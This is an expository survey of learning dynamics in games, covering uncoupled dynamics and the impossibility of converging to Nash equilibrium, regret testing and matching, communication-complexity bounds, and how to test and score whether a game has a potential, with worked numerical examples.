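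Each player mixes over three actions, so the profiles fill a solid four-dimensional body with no holes, and one can stretch a sheet across the loop of equilibria inside it. If every point of the sheet moves as the rule prescribes, its edge stays fixed, because equilibria are rest points. Everywhere else V falls towards its lowest value, which it takes on the loop, so after enough time the whole sheet lies inside a thin ring around the loop. But the sheet is still in one piece and still spans the loop, which is impossible inside a ring with a hole in the middle, so no such rule exists. Milionis and colleagues make this precise with the Conley index, a tool from topology, and also prove a version for play in discrete steps.

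The proof does not depend on who knows which payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) state in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* that the rule need not be uncoupled or raise any player's payoff. Even a coordinator who knew both payoff functions could not design a rule of this kind, so the result is broader than Hart and Mas-Colell's in that respect.

The result is narrower in two other ways. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the game is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs, which almost all games lack, and that the definition of convergence is the strictest of several. If a coordinator picks one equilibrium on the loop and sends play straight towards it, play reaches that equilibrium from every starting point that is not already an equilibrium. This rule fails under that definition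 only because a tiny push away from another equilibrium on the loop sends play a long way to the chosen one, so V can't have the same value at both.

Milionis and colleagues show that this rule meets even the strict definition in games without such ties. The difficulty is then computing an equilibrium to aim at. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable, because a rule that converged in every game and whose steps players could compute quickly would imply a fast method for finding Nash equilibria. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists. Biggar and colleagues prove a weaker version of the conjecture for rules whose V is also quick to compute.

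Allowing approximate equilibria does not always remove the impossibility. Milionis and colleagues prove that a version of it still holds after small changes to the payoffs, so it covers more than a single unusual game. This version assumes that every approximate equilibrium is a rest point of the rule, which is a strong requirement. In the original game, the approximate equilibria still form a ring when the tolerance is 0.09 and payoffs range from 0 to 1.

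Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is the more important of the two for the designer of a system with private objectives, because it does not require ties between payoffs. The mismatching game has a single equilibrium, and a coordinator who knew the three private numbers could steer play to it.

### Which conditions can be dropped

Moving from continuous time to discrete steps does not rescue the players in the loop game, and in the mismatching game it does not matter whether they seek higher payoffs. Relaxing other conditions does change the outcome:

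- If the players share their objectives, the rule ẋ = x* − x converges in any family of games that each have one equilibrium. The cost of calculating x* remains.
- If the family is narrower, an uncoupled rule can succeed, as it does when the mismatching players know that their private numbers are equal.
- Players with memory can do better. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, report that a rule with extra internal variables learned the equilibrium of Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample, but they prove that no single rule of this kind works in every game.
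- Randomness also helps. Milionis and colleagues note that players who keep jumping to random profiles will eventually come as close to an equilibrium as one likes, though this can take exponentially long.
- The demand that displacements die out exponentially can also give way. So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, study mixed equilibria that satisfy a weaker form of stability. Players who start nearby and adjust gradually towards smoothed best replies can reach these, with an error that shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/2) after T rounds.
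- The goal itself can change. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that uncoupled rules do reach correlated equilibria in every game, and remark that some coordination has to enter either through the rule or through the kind of equilibrium.

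## What players can reach without assuming any structure, and how long it takes

The theorem in the previous section covers players who react deterministically to the current profile alone. A designer who knows nothing about the game has three other options. Players can remember past rounds and search at random, but this becomes very slow as the number of players grows. They can keep internal variables that track how their payoffs change, but these variables have to suit the particular game. They can also accept a correlated equilibrium in place of a Nash equilibrium, but a correlated equilibrium describes only the long-run record of play.

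### Random search with a memory of two rounds

Players who keep choosing at random will sooner or later hit a pure equilibrium, one in which nobody randomises, if the game has one. The hard part is stopping there, because no player can recognise an equilibrium alone. Firm 1 can see that it has no reason to move, but it can't see whether firm 3 has one. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, solve this with a rule that looks back two rounds:

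- If all players made the same choices in both rounds, and the player's own choice was a best reply to the others', it repeats that choice.
- Otherwise it picks one of its choices at random, all equally likely.

When a profile repeats, all players run the same test at the same moment. If the profile is an equilibrium, everyone passes and play stays there. Otherwise, at least one player fails and randomises, so the repetition eventually breaks. Hart and Mas-Colell prove that play ends at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one.

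Suppose the three firms may each produce 10, 20 or 30 units. Of the 27 possible profiles, the four that could pass the test in the single-bit rule are also the equilibria here. A random draw lands on an equilibrium with probability 4/27, and the next draw repeats it with probability 1/27, so the search takes about 185 rounds on average. During the search the firms together earn about 1,000 a round, compared with 1,200 to 1,400 at the equilibria. The number of rounds grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with two choices each and a single equilibrium would need about a million rounds.

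Players who remember only the last round cannot always reach a pure equilibrium, even if they randomize. A player cannot see the others' payoffs, so whenever its last choice was a best reply, the last round's choices might be the only pure equilibrium, and it must repeat its choice. Hart and Mas-Colell give a three-player game where this rule prevents that. Each player chooses heads, tails or pass, and the only pure equilibrium is for all three to pass, which gives each a payoff of 6. If one player passes, the other two get 2 or 3 each, and if two pass, everybody gets 0. Between heads and tails, each player prefers the opposite of its predecessor's choice, with player 3 preceding player 1. If play starts at heads, tails, heads, only one player at a time has a reason to move. That player may try passing, but neither of the others gains by joining it, so two players never pass at once and play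 never reaches the equilibrium. A two-round memory is enough, because a player making a best reply then has to stay put only if everyone made the same choices in both rounds. A one-round memory is enough for two players if each always has a unique best reply.

The rule also depends on every firm following it. Firm 3 earns 100 at (30, 20, 10) but 200 at (20, 20, 20), so it could keep randomising whenever the firms reach an equilibrium where it earns 100, and wait for one where it earns 200.

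Mixed equilibria need longer memories. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, players wait until a whole block of rounds repeats, then check whether their frequencies in that block were nearly best replies. A refined version brings the long-run frequencies of play to an approximate equilibrium in every game. But if players see only the last R rounds, no rule can make their actual probabilities settle near equilibrium in every game, however large R is. In the mismatching game, for example, chance will eventually produce R rounds in a row in which player 1 shows heads and players 2 and 3 show tails. Player 1 should still mix evenly. In another game, player 1 has the same payoffs but players 2 and 3 always prefer tails, so the same R rounds occur and player 1 should always show heads. Player 1 has the same information in both games, so it must play the same way in both. Players can avoid this problem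 if they can store a note for as long as they need it, because they can then record that the search is over.

Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that exhaustive experimentation is a key part of the rules that succeed. In the mismatching game, even barring players from their currently worst choice would turn the rule into best-reply play, which doesn't converge.

### Regret testing, for players who see only their rewards

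The two-round rule requires each player to know its own payoff function and see everyone's choices. Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret testing*, found a rule that needs neither. It comes as close to Nash equilibrium as desired in any finite two-player game, although the players need not know that they have an opponent. Talebi describes the payoff-based version, which works roughly as follows:

1. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long block of rounds.
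2. At a few random moments in the block, the player tries each of its choices in turn and notes the rewards.
3. At the end of the block, it compares the average reward of each tested choice with its average reward in the ordinary rounds. The difference is an estimate of its regret for not having made that choice throughout.
4. If any estimate exceeds a tolerance, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

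Suppose Alice earns 1 if two coins match, Bob earns 1 if they differ, and the tolerance is 0.05. If Alice shows heads 70% of the time and Bob 40%, Alice earns 0.46 a round on average but would earn 0.60 by always showing tails, so her regret is 0.14. Bob's is 0.16. Both regrets exceed the tolerance, so both players draw new probabilities. If they draw 52% and 47%, their regrets are about 0.03 and 0.02, and both keep those probabilities. When every player's regret is small, nobody can gain much by changing strategy alone, so the profile is an approximate Nash equilibrium.

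About one random pair of strategies in a hundred passes both tests. With exact estimates, the search would take about 120 blocks on average, or 1.2 million rounds if each block lasts 10,000. The blocks have to be long because the estimates are noisy. With 500 test rounds for each side of the coin, chance typically moves an estimate by about 0.02, which is enough to make a player occasionally abandon a good strategy.

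Germano and Lugosi extended the rule to games with any finite number of players. In one version, a satisfied player still draws a new strategy occasionally. In another, the tolerance shrinks over time so that play converges to an exact equilibrium in almost all games. Talebi reports that the time needed to get within ε of equilibrium grows like (1/ε)^C, where C is proportional to the total number of choices across all players. If C equaled that total, three firms with three choices each would need 2^9 = 512 times as long to halve the error. Talebi also doubts that the version with a shrinking tolerance would work if players fell out of step, so a designer should plan on a shared clock.

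Babichenko (2012), in *Completely uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibria*, proves that no rule based on rewards alone makes play settle for good, with probability 1, on a pure equilibrium in almost all games that have one. An earlier version of the paper (Babichenko, 2010) shows that such rules with finite memory cannot even make the share of rounds spent at pure equilibria approach 100% in almost all of these games. Hart and Mas-Colell had suspected something similar, since players who see only rewards must keep experimenting even when they seem to be at an equilibrium.

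This matters less in practice than it may seem, because Babichenko also gives payoff-based rules that settle on approximate equilibria. Talebi describes a rule by H. Peyton Young, related to the rule with moods in the second section, that keeps play at pure equilibria at least 1 − ε of the time for any small experimentation rate ε. This holds if the game has a pure equilibrium and every group of players can affect somebody outside it.

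### Rules with internal variables

In the mismatching game, gradient play spirals away from equilibrium because each player responds to the next player's current position, which is already changing. Toonsi and Shamma study players who keep internal variables that record how their payoffs have moved. In a simple version, each player keeps a running average of its payoffs, estimates the trend from the gap between its current payoffs and that average, and responds to the payoffs it expects a little later.

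For example, suppose each player adds to its slope four times the change in that slope since the previous step, then moves by a tenth of the total. No player uses another's payoffs. From (0.6, 0.5, 0.5), where ordinary gradient play moved away from equilibrium, ten steps of this rule cut the distance to equilibrium from 0.10 to about 0.035.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, whose proof relies on the diagonal entries of J all being zero. Internal variables add rows and columns to J whose diagonal entries can be negative, because a running average can decay to its resting value under a rule that does not depend on the equilibrium.

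In 2023 Toonsi and Shamma proved that, in games where players interact in pairs, such rules exist for every isolated equilibrium in which all players use all their choices. They later extended the result to all finite games, under a mild regularity condition, and to players who see only their own rewards. Play must start near the equilibrium, but the same rule still works if the payoffs change slightly. In a simulation of the mismatching game, it was enough for one player to forecast while the other two used ordinary gradient play.

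The proof shows that a suitable rule exists, but the players cannot find it without knowing the whole game, and a rule that works in one game may fail in another. For example, doubling player 1's payoffs in the mismatching game changes neither that player's preferences nor the equilibrium, but the forecasting rule above then drives play away from the equilibrium, with displacements growing by about 24% a step. In the 2023 paper, Toonsi and Shamma prove that every linear rule of this kind that works in the mismatching game fails for some rescaling of one player's payoffs.

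Converting payoffs to a standard scale would not remove the problem. In the later paper, Toonsi and Shamma construct two four-player games. In one, player 1's payoff depends on player 2's choice, player 2's on player 3's, player 3's on player 4's, and player 4's on player 1's. In the other, players 1 and 4 affect each other's payoffs, and so do players 2 and 3. Each player's payoff matrix is the same in both games, and so is the mixed equilibrium. The two J matrices differ only in that the columns for players 2 and 4 have changed places. Because each player has an even number of choices, this takes an odd number of column swaps, which reverses the sign of the determinant. If all displacements die out exponentially, the sign of the determinant depends only on the size of the matrix. So no rule can make the equilibrium stable in both games.

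The rules in this theorem respond only to a list of payoffs, one for each choice. A player who also knew whose choices affected its payoffs could tell the two games apart and use a different rule in each.

Some mixed equilibria are not worth reaching in this way. Suppose two players each choose between two options, and each earns 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. In the equilibrium where both mix evenly, each earns 0.5 on average, compared with 1 in either pure equilibrium. The players can reach the even mix only with learning rules that are unstable in themselves, and a player using such a rule may fail to settle on the better option even when each option's payoff is fixed.

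### Correlated equilibrium through regret matching

Regret matching, described in the second section, works in every finite game. The two drivers who can each dare or swerve show why. Suppose that after ten rounds driver 1's record is as follows:

| Driver 1 | Driver 2 | Rounds | Driver 1 earned | Driver 1's other choice would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | Dare | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Dare | Swerve | 2 | 7 | 6 |
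| Swerve | Dare | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Swerve | Swerve | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If driver 1 had swerved every time it dared, it would have gained 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4, an average of 0.4 over the ten rounds. The rule divides this average by a constant that must exceed 14 here, twice the largest payoff. With a constant of 15, if driver 1 dared in the last round, it swerves in the next with probability 0.4/15, or about 2.7%. If it had dared every time it swerved, it would have lost 1 (3 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −1), so after swerving it swerves again.

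When no such replacement would have raised any player's total, the frequencies of the action profiles in the record form a correlated equilibrium. For driver 1, this means that neither swerving whenever they dared nor daring whenever they swerved would have raised their average payoff over the record. The same condition gives a driver reason to obey a third party that draws profiles with those frequencies. The drivers need no third party here, because their shared history of play correlates their actions.

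Each condition that defines a correlated equilibrium involves only one player's payoffs, so each player can work on its own conditions without knowing anyone else's objective. If all players use regret matching, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. A Nash equilibrium also requires the players' choices to be independent of one another, which no player can ensure alone.

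Players do not even need to know their own payoff functions. Talebi describes a variant in which driver 1 uses the rounds in which it swerved to estimate what swerving would have earned when it dared. It gives each of those rounds more weight if it was more likely to dare at the time, and it keeps experimenting at a slowly falling rate so that it has data on both choices.

The drawback is that play itself may never settle. Talebi averaged play over windows of a few hundred rounds in a coin-matching game and found that regret matching spent long stretches away from the correlated equilibrium, even though the average over all rounds approached it. Regret matching also does not choose among correlated equilibria, so a designer who wants a particular one needs something more.

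### Counting the bits

Random search is slow, and communication complexity shows how much a cleverer rule could improve on it. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each holds part of the input. Here each player starts with its own payoff function, and the players send messages that everyone sees until each knows its part of an equilibrium. Only the messages are counted, not the players' calculations.

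Under an uncoupled rule, players communicate only through their choices, so a lower bound on the bits they must exchange also gives a lower bound on rounds. If each of n players has two choices, together they reveal n bits per round, and a rule that reached equilibrium within t rounds would let them find one by exchanging n × t bits. A problem that takes at least B bits therefore takes at least B/n rounds, or B/(n log₂ s) if each player has s choices. This bound holds for every uncoupled rule, including one in which the players use their early moves as a code to announce their payoffs, and it requires no assumption about what the players want.

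Hart and Mansour prove in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) that finding a pure equilibrium, or establishing that there is none, can take at least 2ⁿ bits for n players with two choices each. They split the players into two teams and give each team a private list of profiles. Every member of a team earns 2 if the profile played is on the team's list. If it is not, two members play a coin-matching game against each other, so one of them always wants to switch choices. A pure equilibrium is therefore a profile that appears on both lists. It was already known that two people with private lists drawn from N items may have to exchange N bits to find out whether the lists overlap, and here N is 2ⁿ.

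| Players | Bits needed, at least | Rounds needed, at least | Time at one round per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 103 | under 2 minutes |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 52,000 | about 15 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 36 million | over a year |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 27 billion | about 870 years |

Hart and Mansour show that the difficulty extends beyond rare worst cases. If coin flips decide which choice each player prefers in every situation, the expected number of bits still grows like 2ⁿ. The number of bits also grows exponentially in games with four choices per player where every sequence of improving moves must end, a class that includes the exact potential games.

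Mixed equilibria are no easier to reach. Hart and Mansour use a variant of the mismatching game in which player 1's equilibrium probability depends on the average of 2ⁿ⁻² numbers in player 2's payoff function. Each number can take two values, and every combination gives a different equilibrium probability. Player 1 must therefore receive at least 2ⁿ⁻² bits, which is about 262,000 for twenty players. The proof applies to exact equilibria, and much of that information may only determine distant decimal places of the probability.

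Players can reach a correlated equilibrium with far less communication than a Nash equilibrium. Each player runs the same algorithm, by Christos Papadimitriou, on its own computer. At each step the algorithm produces a mixed profile that everyone can calculate, and each player announces its own expected payoff under that profile. Hart and Mansour show that the total number of bits sent is at most a polynomial in the number of players and the length of the payoffs. The payoff tables are equally large in both problems, so their size alone can't explain why finding a Nash equilibrium takes so much communication.

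### Whether approximate equilibrium is easier

Hart and Mansour left open the case that matters most to a designer, approximate Nash equilibrium. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) settled it for sufficiently small tolerances in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*. For some constant c > 0, two players with N choices each may need to exchange at least N^c bits, and n players with two choices each may need to exchange at least 2^(cn) bits. Both bounds hold for randomized rules, and the n-player bound holds even if a small fraction of the players may choose arbitrarily.

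In the two-player case, Babichenko and Rubinstein build a game whose approximate equilibria all correspond to the end of a hidden path. One player holds large tables that describe the path, and the other holds the positions at which to read them, so they must exchange messages to follow the path. Checking a proposed profile is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because each player only needs to say whether it would gain much by changing its strategy.

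These bounds describe how the number of bits grows, but they are of little use for small games because the proof shows only that c exists. If c were 0.01, a million choices per player would give a bound of just over one bit. The number of bits needed also depends on the tolerance. Babichenko and Rubinstein note that a number of bits that grows like a power of log N is enough if payoffs range from 0 to 1 and each of two players accepts being able to gain about 0.382 by switching.

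### Who can stop here

Regret matching is enough for a designer who cares only about long-run frequencies. It suits a system that people judge by its totals over many rounds, if they don't mind the current choices continuing to change and will accept whichever correlated equilibrium emerges.

A designer with few players and few choices can also do without structure. The three firms with three outputs each can find a pure equilibrium in about 185 rounds of random search, and if the law lets them share their objectives, each can send the others its table of 27 profits. But for twenty advertisers whose bids have to settle, the designer has to look for structure in the payoffs. Random search could take them about a trillion rounds even with two bids each, and a rule with internal variables would need someone who already knew the game.

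## Checking whether a game has a potential

An exact potential is a function that changes by the mover's gain or loss whenever one player changes strategy. A game can be tested for one without finding the function. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in 1996 that it is enough to check that the movers' payoff changes sum to zero around short cycles of moves.

### The four-step cycle

Suppose that, while everyone else's choices stay fixed, Alice changes her choice, Bob changes his, Alice changes back and Bob changes back. Each step gives the mover a gain, which is negative if the mover loses. The game has an exact potential if and only if the four gains add up to zero for every pair of players, every two choices of each, and every combination of choices by the others. Sandholm (2009) restates this theorem in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*.

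In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. In matching pennies, Alice wins 1 from Bob if their coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. The prisoner's dilemma cycle starts with both players cooperating, and the matching pennies cycle starts with Alice showing heads and Bob showing tails.

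| Step | Prisoner's dilemma | Gain | Matching pennies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice defects | 5 − 3 = +2 | Alice switches to tails | +2 |
| 2 | Bob defects | 1 − 0 = +1 | Bob switches to heads | +2 |
| 3 | Alice cooperates again | 0 − 1 = −1 | Alice switches to heads | +2 |
| 4 | Bob cooperates again | 3 − 5 = −2 | Bob switches to tails | +2 |
| Sum | | 0 | | 8 |

Matching pennies has no potential, because a potential would have to rise four times in a row and end where it started, which is impossible. The prisoner's dilemma has one, which can be built from the players' gains. It is 0 when both cooperate, and adding each mover's gain makes it 2 after one player defects and 3 after both do. The order in which they defect doesn't matter, because the gains around the cycle add up to zero.

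*Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) shows that every symmetric two-player game with two choices, including the prisoner's dilemma, has a potential, and that a symmetric game with three choices has one if it satisfies a single equation.

### Smooth payoffs

If each player chooses a number from an interval and the payoffs have continuous second derivatives, one can shrink the cycle to a point. The condition then becomes

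∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ = ∂²uⱼ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ for every pair of players i and j, at every profile.

In words, player j's choice must affect player i's slope exactly as much as player i's choice affects player j's slope. *Simple Characterizations of Potential Games and Zero-sum Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2018) gives a short derivation of this test, which also comes from Monderer and Shapley.

In the three-firm game, one more unit from any rival lowers a firm's slope by 1. Both sides of the equation are therefore −1 for every pair of firms, and the potential is

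P(x) = 90x₁ + 80x₂ + 70x₃ − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) − (x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

The potential peaks at the equilibrium, (30, 20, 10). The unit costs cancel in the test, so the firms can confirm that a potential exists without revealing their costs.

The same calculation shows why demand has to be linear. If the price is p(s) when total output is s, an extra unit from firm j changes firm i's marginal profit by p′(s) + xᵢ·p″(s). This change is the same for two firms with different outputs only if p″(s) is zero.

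The derivative test can fail when payoffs are not smooth. Suppose the price in the three-firm game cannot fall below zero. The cross-derivatives are then −1 for every firm while total output is below 100, and 0 for every firm above it, so they agree wherever they exist. But the game no longer has a potential. Let firm 3 produce nothing, and suppose firm 1 moves from 0 to 80 units, firm 2 moves from 0 to 40, firm 1 returns to 0, and firm 2 returns to 0. The moving firm's gains are 800, −800, 800 and −1,600, which add up to −800. They would add up to zero if the game had a potential. The test fails here because the payoffs have a kink at a total of 100. Capping each firm's output at 33 units restores the potential, since the total then never reaches the kink.

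Some players choose several numbers at once, such as an advertiser who bids in several auctions. *On Characterizations of Potential and Ordinal Potential Games* (Arefizadeh, Nedić and Dasarathy, 2024) shows that the cross-derivatives must then agree for every pair made up of one number from each of two players.

Payoffs that jump, as a bidder's does when their bid passes the highest rival bid, need a different test. For two players, Hwang and Rey-Bellet take each player's payoff table, subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. The game has a potential if and only if both players end up with the same table. If the choices are continuous, integrals replace the averages.

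### Counting the equations

A game between two sellers with 100 possible prices each has about 24.5 million four-step cycles. Only the 9,801 cycles between neighbouring prices need checking, because the sum around a large cycle is the total of the sums around the small ones inside it. For n players with k choices each, this leaves ½n(n−1)kⁿ⁻²(k−1)² equations. Some of these still follow from the others, and *On Potential Equations of Finite Games* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) constructs a smallest sufficient set of (n−1)kⁿ − nkⁿ⁻¹ + 1 equations.

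| Players | Choices each | All four-step cycles | Neighbouring choices only | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 81 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 100 | 24,502,500 | 9,801 | 9,801 |
| 10 | 2 | 11,520 | 11,520 | 4,097 |
| 20 | 2 | about 50 million | about 50 million | about 9.4 million |

A computer with all the payoffs can check even the last row quickly. But the equations must hold exactly, so a game whose payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous range fails the check with probability 1. Exact potentials come from how people set up a game, for instance when all firms face the same linear price.

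### Who can run the test

No player can run the test alone, but each can do half of the work. For any two choices a and a′ of Alice's and b and b′ of Bob's, each player can calculate a double difference from their own payoffs:

D = u(a′, b′) − u(a′, b) − u(a, b′) + u(a, b).

The sum of the four gains is Bob's D minus Alice's. In the prisoner's dilemma, D is −1 for both players. In matching pennies, it is −4 for Alice and 4 for Bob. A two-player game therefore has an exact potential if and only if the two players' tables of double differences are identical.

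The players can compare their tables without sending them, by using a random fingerprint:

1. They agree on a large prime number p and draw a random number r below it.
2. Each player lists the entries of the table as d₀, d₁, d₂ and so on, calculates d₀ + d₁r + d₂r² + …, and keeps the remainder after dividing by p.
3. Alice announces her remainder, and Bob replies whether his is the same.

For example, if p is 101 and r is 10, the entries 3, 5, 2 give 253, which leaves a remainder of 51 when divided by p, and the entries 3, 5, 4 give 453, which leaves 49. Identical tables always give the same remainder. Different tables of whole numbers smaller than p/2 can give the same remainder for only a few values of r, because the difference between their polynomials has no more roots than its degree. With a prime of about 2.1 billion, the two sellers with 100 prices would miss a difference with probability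 below five in a million. They exchange 63 bits, including r, whereas sending a table at 12 bits an entry would take about 118,000.

*The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (Babichenko, Dobzinski and Nisan, 2018) extends this idea to any number of players. Its protocol uses cycles that lead from one profile to another and back, with every player switching once in each direction. Each player lists its own total gain on every such cycle. The game has an exact potential if and only if the players' gains add up to zero on every cycle. For n players with N choices each, a randomised check of this condition needs at most polynomially many bits in n and log N.

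A version of the test with four-step cycles shows why so few bits are needed. Each player multiplies its gain on each cycle by a random weight from a list that all the players share, adds up the results and announces the remainder after dividing the sum by p. If the game has a potential, the announced numbers add up to a multiple of p; otherwise, they do so with probability 1/p. Twenty advertisers with two bids each would announce 620 bits in total, although each would have to check about five million cycles on its own computer. Babichenko and colleagues also prove that finding an equilibrium can still take exponentially many bits in a game that passes the test.

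A player can check alone if it accepts a stricter condition. The designer publishes a reference table of double differences, and each player compares its own table with it. If all the tables match, the game has a potential. The condition is stricter because players fail it if their tables match one another but not the published one. In the three-firm game, the designer would publish the number −1, the slope of the price, and each firm would confirm that its own slope changes by that amount for each unit of a rival's output.

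### When only the direction of a change has to match

Suppose Bob's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma double. The four gains become 2, 2, −1 and −4, which add up to −1, so the game no longer has an exact potential. But the old potential function still rises whenever the mover gains and falls whenever the mover loses. A game with such a function is called an ordinal potential game. The function is enough for players who only want to know which moves are improvements.

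Recognising an ordinal potential takes far more communication. Babichenko and colleagues prove this with a small game in which x and y are each 0 or 2. Alice picks the row, Bob picks the column, and Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Bottom | 1, y | x, 1 |

If x and y are both 2, the players can circle from top left to top right, bottom right, bottom left and back, and every mover gains. Otherwise at least one of these moves lowers the mover's payoff, which breaks the cycle. A larger game combines many copies of this one in a single table, each with its own x and y, and adds bonuses that make both players prefer higher-numbered copies, so no cycle can run between copies. Alice knows all the x's and Bob knows all the y's. The large game has an ordinal potential if and only if no copy has x and y both equal to 2.

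That is the problem of two people finding out whether their private lists overlap, which Hart and Mansour's bound on finding a pure equilibrium also relies on. For two players, the number of bits grows as a power of the number of choices. For n players with two choices each, it grows exponentially in n, even if the players can use randomness. The fingerprint does not help because random weights can merge many equations into one, but not a list of signs. A designer who wants an ordinal potential therefore has to derive it from how the payoffs arise. Arefizadeh and colleagues give some sufficient conditions for games with strictly or strongly convex costs.

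### What spoils the exact test

The exact test can fail just because the players' payoffs are in different units. Doubling Bob's payoffs is like recording them in a currency worth half as much, so it changes none of his decisions. With two players and whole-number payoffs, dividing each player's table of double differences by the largest whole number that divides all its entries corrects for this. In the example, Bob's −2 becomes −1, which matches Alice's. The game therefore has a weighted potential, meaning that each player's gain is a fixed positive multiple of the change in P.

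Noise is a bigger problem. Suppose the three firms' profit figures are off by 50 in a typical round, and they average 100 rounds at each profile. Each average is then off by about 5, and the sum around a cycle, which combines eight averages, is off by about 14. If the firms move in steps of 10 units, each double difference is −100, and a true mismatch of 20 between two firms would be hard to tell from chance. Some equations will also seem to fail when they hold. Even if the two sellers' game had an exact potential, about 450 of its 9,801 equations would be off by more than twice the typical error.

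The fingerprint does not work for noisy payoffs, because tables that differ only in the second decimal place give unrelated remainders. The players have to send the estimates instead, or at least those for a random sample of cycles.

Players can also lie. If the advertisers announce their numbers in turn, the last one can always make the test succeed by choosing the number that completes the total, so they should all announce at the same time. Even then, any player can make the test fail by announcing a random number. A player who knows the designer's reference table can also falsely claim to match it, and only that player's later behavior could expose the lie.

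### Games that nearly pass

Since an exact potential is so rare, it is useful to know how far a game is from having one. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, draw a graph with one point for each profile and a line between any two profiles that differ in one player's choice. They label each line with the mover's gain, and then split these gains into two parts:

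- The potential part consists of the changes in a single function, chosen to fit the gains as closely as possible in the sense of least squares.
- The harmonic part is the remainder. It circulates around the graph, so at every profile the gains from leaving add up to zero.

A third component, called nonstrategic, covers the part of each player's payoff that depends only on the others' choices. It affects how well off players are but not which choices they prefer, so it does not appear in a player's gain from switching choices.

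For two players with two choices each, the harmonic part on every step is a quarter of the cycle's sum. In matching pennies it is 2 per step, which accounts for all the gains, so there is no potential part. The game in which three players each want to mismatch the next splits evenly between the two parts. In its symmetric version, every move brings a gain or loss of 1. The potential part rises by 1 on any move away from a profile where all three show the same side. The harmonic part runs around the other six profiles, in each of which exactly one player wants to switch.

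The split gives a guarantee for games that are close to having a potential. Candogan and colleagues show that if every payoff in one game is within ε of the corresponding payoff in another, no player of the second game can gain more than 2ε by switching away from an equilibrium of the first. For example, if every payoff in the closest potential game is within 5 dollars of the actual payoff, a player at one of the potential game's equilibria can gain at most 10 dollars by switching.

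Bichler and colleagues turn the split into a score called potentialness:

potentialness = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all single-player moves. A score of 1 means that the game has an exact potential, and 0 means that it is purely harmonic.

| Game | Potentialness | Does learning reach a pure equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
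| Matching pennies | 0.00 | No, it has none |
| Shapley's game | 0.36 | No, it has none |
| Battle of the sexes | 0.94 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | Yes |

In the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. The game's score of 0.94 depends on the payoffs that Bichler and colleagues used. If the couple earns 2 and 1 at one event, 1 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different events, the game passes the cycle test exactly and scores 1.00. The score also depends on the units of the payoffs, since doubling Bob's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma lowers its score from 1.00 to about 0.91.

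To see whether the score predicts learning, Bichler and colleagues drew a million games for each combination of number of players and number of choices, with random payoffs between 0 and 1. They sorted the games into 20 bands by score. The players then learned by online mirror descent, a rule that multiplies the probability of each choice by a factor that grows exponentially with its payoff. Play counted as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could raise its payoff by more than a tiny fraction. Games that scored below 0.4 rarely converged, and games above 0.6 mostly did.

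Part of the reason is that low-scoring games less often have a strict equilibrium, where any player who deviated alone would do worse, and mirror descent can settle only at these. But even among games with a strict equilibrium, mirror descent converged more often in those with higher scores. The pattern held when the players started from 25 random profiles instead of an even mix. Individual games with similar scores still behaved quite differently, so the score predicts the behavior of a group of games better than that of a single game. As the number of players or choices grew, random games scored lower on average and their scores varied less.

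The auction results are more useful to a designer, because real payoffs are not random. When everyone knows the values, the all-pay auction, where even the losers pay their bids, had the lowest score. It has no pure equilibrium, and learning did not converge. First-price and second-price auctions scored much higher, as did contests where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, and learning converged in all of them. The first-price auction shows what the score adds, because it fails the monotonicity condition but still scored high and converged. First-price and second-price auctions have identical harmonic parts, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the rule for who wins, not the rule for what they pay.

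Scores improved when each bidder knew only its own value, and they rose with the number of possible values. With two or four possible values, the all-pay auction gained a pure equilibrium, and learning reached it.

Bichler and colleagues also mixed the potential and harmonic parts of each auction in different proportions. Learning began to converge above a certain score, but that score differed between auctions. The 0.4 and 0.6 marks are therefore a rule of thumb for random games and may not hold in a particular market.

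Calculating the score takes much more computation as the game grows. The method uses a matrix with one row and one column for every single-player move, so the number of entries grows in proportion to N²·m^(2N+2) for N players with m choices each. With five choices each, the matrix has 10,000 entries for two players and 25 million for four. For twenty advertisers with two bids each, it would have about 110 trillion. The matrix depends only on the size of the game, so it can be reused for every game of that size.

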